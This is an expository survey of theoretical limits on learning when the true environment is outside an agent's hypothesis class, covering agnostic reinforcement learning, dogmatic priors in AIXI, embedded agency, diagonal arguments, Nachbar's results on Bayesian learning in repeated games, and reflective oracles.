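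Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, restate the general version of this result. With A actions, S states and H steps, some policy classes need a number of episodes proportional to

min{A^H, |Π|, SA} / ε².

The learner can always come close to this number by taking random actions and weighting the results, by trying the policies one by one, or by learning about each state separately. In large problems, all three methods may be impractical. The dependence on the number of policies is direct here, but only logarithmic in supervised learning.

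Some large policy classes are still easy to learn. Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step, in any deterministic environment. If each policy presses the second button in one state, a different state for each policy, and the first button everywhere else, the class can be enormous, but its spanning capacity is only H + 1. If the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state, the spanning capacity determines how many samples it needs, up to a factor of about H log |Π|.

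Without such a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct a class whose spanning capacity is 2 to a power of order √H log H, but learning it to an accuracy of 2^(−√H) takes a number of episodes exponential in H. The environment contains a vast number of combination locks, and the learner never gets the same lock twice. They also identify an extra structural condition that makes learning efficient, but leave open whether a single condition separates the learnable classes from the rest.

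### What a simulator can restore

A simulator restores some of a predictor's advantages to an agent, because the agent can undo an action and try another from the same place. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study how much of this access an agent needs. Their hard environments are locks with few hidden states but so many possible observations that the agent almost never sees the same one twice, so it cannot tell whether it has already pressed a wrong button.

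In their first result, the learner may query any state and action. For every H, they construct a class of 2^H policies for which any deterministic algorithm that returns a member of the class needs exponentially many queries to get within 1/8 of the best. The difficulty is exploration, since the learner cannot find the useful states. A missing policy is not the cause, because the class contains an optimal policy and, for any policy in it, the best one-step improvement at each step.

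In a second result, a missing policy does matter. The learner gets a distribution of starting states that covers every state its policies could reach. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add decoy states that the agent could never reach in ordinary play, where the rewards are reversed. From the starting distribution, every fixed sequence of actions earns a reward with probability one half at the later steps, so the learner gets no information about the right sequence. Getting within 1/16 of the best again takes exponentially many samples. The proof relies on a policy class that does not contain an optimal policy. When the class does contain one, two standard algorithms fail, but whether every algorithm must fail remains open.

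In the positive result, the learner has both the starting distribution and the ability to return to any state it has already seen. It needs only polynomially many samples for any policy class, even one without an optimal policy, if the environment has few hidden states, each observation belongs to only one of them, and the starting distribution covers every possible transition well enough. The learner builds a small imitation of the environment that gives nearly the right value for every policy in the class, then picks the policy with the highest value there.

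The benefit of expert advice also depends on realizability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can ask an expert about its actions. If the expert's policy is in the class, these queries can remove the dependence on spanning capacity. If it isn't, the learner may need a number of queries proportional to the spanning capacity, even when some policy in the class earns exactly as much as the expert.

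### Failures when the truth is in the class

Some failures in this section occur even when no hypothesis is missing. Suppose a Bayesian agent at the 20-step lock starts with equal weight on all 2^20 combinations. The truth is in its class, so its total excess log loss is at most ln(2^20), or 13.9 nats. It predicts almost perfectly, because it expects each attempt to fail and nearly every attempt does. But the bound on its log loss does not limit how many attempts go unrewarded, and the agent needs about half a million on average to open the lock.

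A prior can also prevent exploration altogether. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can have a *dogmatic prior*. For example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.01 to the real world and 0.99 to a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy "do nothing", but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With values scaled between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent does nothing as long as that has a higher expected value. Meanwhile, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their weights never change. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy and any small threshold, some universal prior makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as its expected future reward stays above the threshold. The merging theorem's guarantee still holds for AIXI's predictions of what it will see.

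*Thompson sampling* overcomes this prior. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and draws again. In the dogmatic example, it eventually draws the real world and deviates, and nothing terrible happens. In 2016, Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved that if the truth is in a countable class, the expected value of a version of this method approaches the best value available from the agent's current position. That comparison doesn't count value the agent has already lost. If the threatened punishment is real, the agent sometimes draws the harmless world and deviates into a trap, where even the best policy may be worth nothing.

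The proof that regret grows more slowly than time assumes a condition on discounting and a *recoverability* condition, which excludes permanent traps. Recoverability requires that, as time passes, the best value an agent can still expect after following any policy approaches the best value it could expect had it acted optimally from the start.

The theorem also requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, Thompson sampling can settle on A, the worse arm of the slot machine. The agent pulls A with probability w, the weight on the A-favouring hypothesis. Whenever w is above 0.73, the evidence from A outweighs the evidence from B on average, so w tends to rise and the agent pulls B less often. With positive probability, it tries B only finitely many times. This can happen even though every state is recoverable and the agent loses nothing by pulling B once.

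## Why an agent inside its world cannot have the true world in its prior

An agent whose hypothesis class lacks the true environment can keep taking a bad action forever, so a designer has good reason to include that environment in the prior. This may be impossible for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the environment it models and acts on. The three main arguments that it is impossible concern the agent's size, the computation needed to run its hypotheses, and worlds that change in response to its predictions. Each argument rules out a different kind of knowledge and has gaps.

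### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy is smaller than her world, and a complete model of it would include a complete model of Emmy, which would already take up all the room she has.

Suppose an agent has 8 bits of memory, and its world consists of that memory and one switch. The memory has 256 possible configurations and the world has 512, so the agent cannot have a separate configuration for each state of the world. Adding memory does not help, because it also enlarges the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proves a general version for an agent inside a simulated environment that can run any algorithm. The agent's finite number of internal states limits its capacity and therefore how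 it can behave.

An embedded agent therefore cannot keep an exact record of the current state of the world. But a hypothesis is a rule, and a short rule can describe an enormous world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Its rules fit in a few lines however large the grid is, and if the starting pattern is simple, a short program can generate the grid's entire history.

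Such a description can even include the agent, because a program can contain its own source code. For example, anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* A program that outputs its own source code in this way is a *quine*. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 implies that any program can be rewritten so that it obtains its own code and computes with it. So the agent's size alone does not keep a true rule out of its prior.

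### The cost of running a hypothesis

A Bayesian agent must also compute the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the agent's observations. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy argues that the hypotheses must have lower computational complexity than the agent, because the agent has to work with all of them.

Suppose an agent takes a trillion steps each round and runs a thousand hypotheses in that time. A hypothesis that describes the whole world, and predicts the agent's behaviour by running the agent's program, needs a trillion steps for that part alone. That leaves no steps for the rest of the world or the other hypotheses, so the hypothesis cannot be one of the thousand. Giving the agent its own source code through quining does not help, because running that code to predict its own behaviour would start an endless chain of copies. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*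 calls this limit *irreflexivity*, meaning that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis computationally more complex than itself and so cannot model itself perfectly.

Kosoy concludes that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Every hypothesis in the class has low complexity, so the agent assigns probability one to the world having low complexity, and no evidence can change that. Demski and Garrabrant offer a more charitable reading, at least for AIXI. Its excess log loss against any computable predictor is bounded whether or not the world is computable, so they say AIXI assumes that all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is. This defence works for prediction, but they acknowledge that the existing optimality results for actions need the true environment to be in the class.

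The argument from computational limits has a gap, because a hypothesis may be able to predict an agent without running it. If an agent deliberates for a trillion steps but always presses the same button, a one-step hypothesis predicts its action perfectly. To close the gap, we need a world that no hypothesis can predict without running the agent.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Kosoy gives an informal example of such a world, in which nobody can tell you what you are about to do if you will listen to the prediction and then do the opposite. The formal version is a *diagonal argument*. For any computable predictor of coin flips, we can construct a sequence in which each flip lands on the side to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

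The table does this for Laplace's rule of succession. Ties go to tails.

| Round | Predictor's probability of heads | Outcome | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | heads | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.5 | tails | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | heads | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.5 | tails | 1 |
| 6 | 0.429 | heads | 1.22 |

The outcomes alternate, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot learn. The predictor gives each outcome a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least one bit per round.

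A designer could respond by adding the hypothesis "tails and heads alternate" to the class with a prior weight of one half. The new predictor has its own worst sequence. It gives heads a probability of 0.25 on the first round, so the sequence starts with heads. This reduces the alternating hypothesis's weight to zero, and the sequence continues with tails, tails, heads, tails, heads and so on.

Adding more sequences to the mixture cannot fix this. If a Bayes mixture gives its own worst sequence a weight of 1/1024, the bound on excess loss implies that its total loss on that sequence is at most 10 bits. But it loses at least one bit every round, so after 11 rounds it has lost at least 11 bits, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to any positive weight, so no computable mixture contains its own worst sequence. Since that sequence is itself computable, no computable mixture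 contains every computable sequence.

Computing that sequence takes only slightly more work than running the predictor. Given the history, finding the next outcome takes one run of the predictor and a comparison of its predicted probability with one half. Shortcuts in the predictor don't change this, because computing the sequence uses the same shortcuts. An embedded agent's world can do this much computation, because it already runs the agent.

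Hilary Putnam introduced the diagonal argument to this subject in 1963 to attack Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the conclusion that no computable predictor converges to the right predictions on every computable sequence. A mixture over all computable hypotheses does converge on every such sequence, but it is not computable.

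The mixture in Solomonoff's predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, which seems to offer a way around the problem. Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the predictor only partly escapes Putnam's argument. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a whole sequence from below, but the predicted probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two such probabilities, and this ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise.

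Sterkenburg's proof that no program can approach these predictions from below is another diagonal argument. If a program could, we could use it to build a computable sequence by writing ones until the estimated probability of another one passed one half, then writing a zero, and repeating this forever. Each run of ones would end, because the predictor learns computable patterns. But each zero would come when the predictor assigned a one a probability above one half, so its predictions would never converge on this sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem that they must. In practice, anyone who uses the predictor must decide when to stop improving each estimate. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor with its own worst sequence.

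Statisticians reached a similar conclusion about calibration. In 1982, Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian weather forecaster is certain, under its own prior, that it will be calibrated. He doubted that any prior could ensure calibration for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For any prior, Oakes makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most one half, the true chance is x + ½, and otherwise it is 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. In a comment published with Oakes's paper, Dawid gave a deterministic version in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half.

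These proofs show that every computable predictor fails in some world, but not that it fails in the actual world. Weather is not affected by forecasts of it, but some things do respond to predictions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road differently, no map can be accurate. An embedded agent's predictions are physical states of its world, so other parts of that world may be able to respond to them.

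### Four cases

Gelb applies irreflexivity to four cases that matter for AI alignment. The arguments above are stronger in some of them than in others.

The first is the physical world, which Gelb considers non-realizable because of its complexity. The arguments from size and computation make this very plausible for an agent that acts in the open world. But a hypothesis only has to predict what the agent observes, so an agent whose only input is a clock could have the true environment in its class, however complicated the rest of the universe is.

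An agent may also run on hardware in its environment. In the usual formal setting, the agent's actions enter the environment from outside, so its hypotheses do not need to predict the agent itself. This fails when something in the environment changes the agent's memory or code. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) formalizes this situation. In its intermediate version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, although a separate machine still computes the agent's actions. For every agent there is then an environment that responds to the agent's code, rather than its predictions, and always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to any other. No agent can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

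In their full version, the environment also computes the agent. They suggest picturing the agent as a patch of cells in the Game of Life, with a pattern at its centre called its heart. The agent earns 1 at each step while the heart survives, and moving patterns from outside the patch can destroy it. The best agent is the starting program, up to a given length, with the highest expected total reward under a distribution ρ over environments. The definition does not require the agent to model itself, because someone outside the world evaluates each program and picks the best. That program handles self-reference only as well as it needs to.

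The person who chooses ρ, rather than the agent, now needs a good model. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", the universe we live in. Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider Orseau and Ring's full version too general to be useful and make a smaller change to AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. But the process that generates its actions is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture, so the mixture does not contain the true distribution over the whole sequence. Because they have no useful guarantee about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter assume the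 worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Suppose the environment just copies the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never settles on the copying rule, and its total log loss grows without limit. AIXI's usual mixture has bounded loss in the same environment. The joint predictor treats actions as evidence, so it can shift weight to hypotheses that predict the actions well but the copies badly.

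Solomonoff's mixture gives some probability to programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. If the predictor rescales them to sum to one, it learns every deterministic environment in its class, even against an adversary. The question remains open for environments with randomness. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, so their result removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent would behave badly.

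Gelb's third case is an agent that modifies itself, which Gelb argues requires a self-model that irreflexivity prevents from being perfect. But some changes do not need a perfect model. A program can read its own code and prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, without predicting what it will sort. Trusting a successor whose decisions the agent cannot foresee is harder. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents in Orseau and Ring's framework that treat their future selves as ordinary parts of the environment. In their logical model, one simple approach lets the agent put off an important task forever, because it always trusts its future self to do it. Another prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe changes.

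The last case is agents that predict one another. Gelb describes a powerful predictor, Omega, with a perfect model of another agent, Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, that model would contain Omega's model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself. If each predicts by running the other's program, each must take more steps than the other, which is impossible. Games between learners raise the same difficulty even when neither player simulates the other.

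### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could be much smaller than its world and still have the right model of it. It might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but only be able to work out their consequences very roughly. They call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*.

An agent's limited computing power can make a true hypothesis useless. Suppose a box produces zeros and ones, and an agent gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses. One is that the digits are fair coin flips. The other, which is true, is that they are the results of a specific calculation that the agent has no time to carry out. The true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to each digit that appears, but the agent can't compute this, and if it has no idea what the calculation gives, it may use 0.5 instead. Both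 hypotheses then assign probability 2^(−n) to the first n digits, so their weights stay at one half no matter how many digits the agent sees.

An agent that instead puts probabilities on the logical facts themselves, and updates whenever it proves something, is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent's prior over mathematical facts therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and that its beliefs oscillate wildly as it conditions on more true theorems. Logical induction avoids this by giving up ordinary Bayesian updating for mathematical claims.

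### Two hard hypotheses and one easy question

A commenter on Gelb's post challenges an assumption behind the argument from limited computation, that a learner must be able to run its hypotheses. In the commenter's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every *graph*, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The learner considers two hypotheses, that the number is the size of the largest *clique* (a group in which every pair is joined) or that it is the size of the largest *independent set* (a group in which no pair is joined). Both sizes are NP-hard to compute.

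However, the learner can choose which graphs to ask about, so it can ask about a graph of 100 points in which every pair is joined. If the answer is 100, the function gives the size of the largest clique, and if the answer is 1, it gives the size of the largest independent set. This one question identifies the true hypothesis, even though the learner could not evaluate either hypothesis on a difficult graph. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class, not on the complexity of each hypothesis in it.

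The example shows that learning which hypothesis is true can be much easier than running it. This works because the learner is free to ask a question whose answer is easy to compute under either hypothesis. A learner that only sees large irregular graphs might never find out which hypothesis is true. Even after learning that the function measures cliques, the learner cannot predict the answer for a difficult graph, so it is logically uncertain about the output of a rule it knows to be true.

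Kosoy replied that the objection is correct but "mostly immaterial" because, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She considers it extremely implausible that a class could be possible to specify in practice, feasible to learn, and contain an exact description of the real universe. By "possible to specify", she means that people can write the learning algorithm without already knowing everything about the universe. People build learning algorithms because they lack that knowledge, so the class has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

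This is an unproven judgement about plausibility. The class of all computer programs is easy to specify, and it contains the universe if physics is computable, but the diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every program in it. To refute Kosoy, someone would need to find a much narrower class that still contains the universe, without knowing in advance what the universe is like.

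## Players who must predict each other

The diagonal argument requires an environment that computes an agent's prediction and then does the opposite. An opponent in a game may do this simply to win. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. A player who could predict the other would win every round, so each has a reason to be unpredictable.

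### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Game theorists study learning in games that the same players repeat forever, observing every past move. They call a policy a *strategy*. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff, given a belief about the opponent's strategy. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of repeated matching pennies is for both players to flip fair coins in every round, whatever has happened before.

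Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied repeated games in which each player knows their own payoffs, has a private prior over the other's strategies, and plays a best response to it. The two priors can be very different, as long as each contains a grain of truth about the other player's strategy. They proved that both players then come to predict the future of the game accurately, and that their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

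To each player, the opponent's strategy is part of the environment, so merging of opinions makes the player's predictions accurate. Each player then best-responds to a nearly correct forecast, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But the forecasts are only reliable on-policy, so a player may be wrong about how the opponent would react to a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer show that some equilibrium has approximately the same play, and they construct it by changing the strategies only in situations that never arise.

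### A small class that works

If both learners consider the same class of strategies, the theorem applies when the class contains each learner's best response to its prior over the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that any Nash equilibrium is a trivial example. Each player considers only the other's equilibrium strategy, so neither has anything to learn.

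Kalai and Lehrer's more interesting example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, discussed earlier. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy in the class never defects first. A player who believes the opponent's strategy is in this class expects the opponent to defect forever after any defection, and so does best to defect too. Before any defection, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and each choice corresponds to a strategy in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

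Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class breaks this property. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier game, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a player gives a weight of about 0.9 to "cooperate once, then defect forever" and about 0.1 to tit-for-tat. The player's best plan is to defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2, to see whether the opponent cooperates again in round 3. This plan has an expected discounted total of 14.66, compared with 14 for always defecting. No strategy in the enlarged class defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2.

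### Best responses in matching pennies

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996; journal version 1997) starts with a class of three strategies for matching pennies: flip a fair coin every round, always play heads, and always play tails. A player who gives each of them positive weight can learn to predict any of them. But a best response has to depend on what the player learns, and all three strategies ignore it. One best response for the matcher is to copy the opponent's first move in every later round. The mismatcher can instead play the opposite of that move.

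Suppose both players do this and both happen to start with heads. From round 2 onwards, the matcher plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails, so the matcher loses every round. After round 2, the matcher has seen both heads and tails, so the fair coin is the only hypothesis left. Every strategy earns 0 on average against a fair coin, so the matcher sees no reason to change.

Now suppose the class contains every deterministic strategy that can compute its move in round n within n² steps, each with positive weight. A simple way to respond is to run the first n strategies on a list in round n, ignore any that have already been wrong, and play against the rest. This takes on the order of n³ steps.

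Nachbar's argument shows that no strategy that runs within n² steps is a best response for the matcher. Suppose some strategy s in this class were one. Swapping heads and tails in its output gives a new strategy that takes no longer to run, so it is also in the class and has positive weight in the matcher's prior. If the matcher plays s against this new strategy, it loses every round and, because its prior contains a grain of truth, comes to expect to lose. Flipping a coin would earn 0 a round on average instead of −1, so s cannot be a best response.

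Enlarging the class to allow n³ steps adds the simple response to the old class. The swap works in the larger class too, though, and the simple response to that class takes on the order of n⁴ steps. The class of all computable strategies has the same problem. A prior can give each computable strategy positive weight, because there are only countably many. But the swapped version of a computable strategy is also computable, so every best response is uncomputable.

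Randomizing does not help. If a best response sometimes randomizes between two moves, both must have the same expected payoff, so always choosing the first is also a best response. That simpler strategy has a swapped version that defeats it.

The class of all strategies, computable or not, contains every best response to its members. But the diagonal argument applies to any way of predicting the opponent, so no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy in this class.

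| Strategies each player considers | Includes best responses to priors that can learn the whole class? | Can one prior learn to predict them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | yes | yes |
| Fair coin, always heads, always tails | no | yes |
| All computable in n² steps | no | yes |
| All computable | no | yes |
| All | yes | no |

### What Nachbar proved

Nachbar's 1997 theorem extends this argument to many games. It applies to *neutral* classes of strategies, which, roughly, do not depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike, include simple variants such as the swapped strategy, and contain a deterministic version of every strategy that randomizes. Classes defined by a limit on memory or computation are typically neutral. If neither player has a move that is at least as good as every other move whatever the opponent does, and both players are impatient enough, then no priors let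 both players learn to predict every strategy in a neutral class while also having best responses inside it. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games, this holds however patient the players are. The result for impatient players does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is a best response to any belief if a player cares little about the future.

The theorem shows that a player cannot guarantee success simply by considering a wide range of strategies, though it does not imply that learning must fail in any particular game. Suppose a player in matching pennies gives the fair coin a weight of 0.98 and gives "always heads" and "always tails" 0.01 each. If the opponent plays heads ten times in a row, the weight on "always heads" rises to 0.91, and flipping a coin is no longer a best response. Flipping a coin throughout, which is the equilibrium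 strategy, is a best response only if the player gives both alternatives a weight of exactly zero from the beginning. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, but only because the players already had equilibrium beliefs.

This problem differs from that of a learner who never considered a coin with bias 0.6. Adding 0.6 to that learner's class solves the problem, because the coin doesn't change in response. In a game, enlarging the class changes the players' best responses, and the new best responses may again be missing from the class. One player can easily have a grain of truth, for example if the opponent always plays heads. The contradiction arises when both players are assumed to have a grain of truth and both use the same broad class. Nachbar concludes that it would be paradoxical to require rational players always to regard their own best strategies as possible for their opponents.

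*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published 2005) proves a more general theorem with weaker assumptions. Nachbar calls the strategy that defeats a player's own strategy an *evil twin*. His main example is *fictitious play*, in which each player believes that the other is flipping a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The players could learn any such bias, but a best response to this belief depends on the opponent's past moves, so neither player behaves like such a coin. Nachbar observes that each player is, in effect, sure of being the more sophisticated one.

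Suppose both players use Laplace's rule to estimate the other's bias and choose heads whenever they are indifferent. In round 1 both play heads. The matcher then plays heads and the mismatcher tails for two rounds, both play tails for three, the matcher plays tails and the mismatcher heads for four, and both play heads for five. An observer would soon notice the pattern, but neither player considers a hypothesis that could describe it. Their estimates of the bias still approach one half, and the long-run frequencies of their moves approach those of the equilibrium.

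### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make each player slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs and assume nothing about the players' classes or priors. In their example, the players compete for small prizes, such as an ice cream cone when both choose heads and a milkshake when both choose tails. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other does.

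Suppose both players care only about the current round and predict each other well. They cannot both be certain of their own moves, because each would then predict the other's move and one of them would want to switch. So at least one player must be randomizing, and a rational player randomizes only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. If the mismatcher expects heads with probability 0.127, for example, the mismatcher's values for the prizes must satisfy an exact equation containing that number. The prediction depends only on the mismatcher's initial beliefs and the moves so far, so there are finitely many such equations in each round. If the mismatcher's values are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they ever satisfy one of these equations is zero. So, with probability one, at least one player predicts badly in every round.

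James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of patience. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every move positive probability. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, and each player learns only the changes to their own payoffs. Players may use any learning method that relies on observed moves, Bayesian or not. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error of the forecasts go to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

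The proof for patient players needs an extra step because these players might reward or punish each other in predictable ways without randomizing. In a game this close to zero-sum, neither player can expect to win much if both forecast accurately. But if one player's next move were nearly certain, the other could exploit it to win more. Both must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact indifference, an event with probability zero.

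By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players could predict each other accurately if all their priors contained a grain of truth. They cannot do so in these games, so at least one player's prior must lack a grain of truth, whatever priors they start with.

This result uses a demanding standard of prediction. Suppose the matcher thinks heads and tails are equally likely, while half of all possible mismatchers, given their tastes, would play heads for certain and the other half would play tails. The matcher's forecast is correct on average across possible opponents but off by 0.5 for each one. Nachbar argues that when payoffs are private, requiring players to predict the strategy an opponent actually uses can be too strong. A more suitable requirement is that they learn the rule that connects an opponent's payoffs to a strategy. Foster and Young acknowledge that an outside observer might still see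 average behaviour that matches an equilibrium, even though the players could not predict each other.

### Weaker requirements

Nachbar's 1997 paper left largely unresolved whether the conflict remains when players randomize and need only come close to a best response. The later paper shows that it does. Being close to optimal at the start of the game is not enough for convergence to equilibrium, because a player could still play badly after some unlikely sequence of moves. Nachbar therefore requires strategies to be within ε of the best after every history the player considers possible. If a randomizing strategy meets this condition, then a deterministic strategy that always plays the randomizing strategy's likelier move falls short of the best by at most ε / ((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is a lower bound on the probability of that move. With two moves and γ = 0.9, this is about 20ε. In matching pennies,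 the deterministic strategy's evil twin makes it fall short by 10 in discounted total payoff, so the contradiction remains unless ε is at least about 0.5, or 0.05 a round.

Requiring less accurate prediction does not resolve the problem either. In the later paper, Nachbar allows players to make bad forecasts in a vanishing share of rounds, but he notes that the proof needs only one sufficiently long stretch in which a player's forecasts are very likely to be accurate.

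Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, challenges a different assumption, Nachbar's requirement that players be able to learn every strategy in the class, including ones no rational opponent would use. Norman shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, and that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Nachbar had conceded that his condition is arguably too strong because it ignores payoffs, but said it was unclear how far a prudent player should use payoffs to rule out strategies.

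Players could also stop being strictly Bayesian. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players frequently test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves and play nearly best responses to their current beliefs. They replace hypotheses that fail, so they do not need to start with the right one. Leike and colleagues keep the Bayesian framework but enlarge the class of strategies by allowing programs to consult a randomizing oracle.

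## Reflective oracles: a class that contains its own best responses

In Nachbar's argument, a player fails because the opponent can work out the player's prediction and do the opposite. Giving both players more computing power does not help. MIRI illustrated this in its 2016 announcement of the paper by Leike and colleagues, using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with this device can predict any opponent that runs an ordinary program, but an opponent with the same device could find out the first player's prediction and do the opposite. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the *reflective oracle*, which avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random.

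### Questions about machines that use the oracle

The machines in this theory are programs that can flip fair coins and consult the oracle. Each one reads a history and outputs 0 or 1, so it can serve as a hypothesis about the next observation or as a policy with two actions. A query to the oracle has the form "Does machine M, given history h, output 1 with probability above p?" M may consult the oracle too, so the oracle's answers must be correct about machines whose behaviour depends on those answers.

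An oracle is *reflective* if it always answers yes when the probability is above p and always answers no when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Leike and colleagues test this definition on a machine designed to create a contradiction. The machine obtains its own source code, asks the oracle whether that code outputs 1 with probability above ½, and then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

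| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | always yes | no |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question yes exactly half the time. If the machine asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, a reflective oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and the machine would output 1 with probability 0.3.

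Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. In Wyeth and colleagues' version of the definition, the oracle has a cutoff somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and answers yes for every threshold below it and no for every threshold above it. Anyone with access to the oracle can find the cutoff to any precision by repeatedly halving the range, and can then treat it as the machine's probability of outputting 1. This gives every machine output probabilities that sum to 1, even if the machine sometimes fails to stop.

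### Why a consistent oracle exists

The table gives a set of permitted chances for each assumed chance of yes. If the assumed chance is below ½, the only permitted chance is 1, and if it is above ½, the only permitted chance is 0. At exactly ½, every chance from 0 to 1 is permitted, so ½ is a *fixed point*, meaning that it belongs to its own permitted set. If the oracle could not randomize, the permitted chance would jump from 1 to 0 and there would be no fixed point.

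The general proof does the same for all questions at once. It starts with an infinite list of the oracle's chance of answering yes to each possible question and each machine's output probabilities. Each assumed list determines a set of permitted lists. Wyeth and colleagues show that this set is never empty, that it contains every weighted average of its members, and that the limit of a sequence of permitted lists is also permitted. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinite lists, then implies that some list belongs to its own permitted set. That list describes a reflective oracle. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

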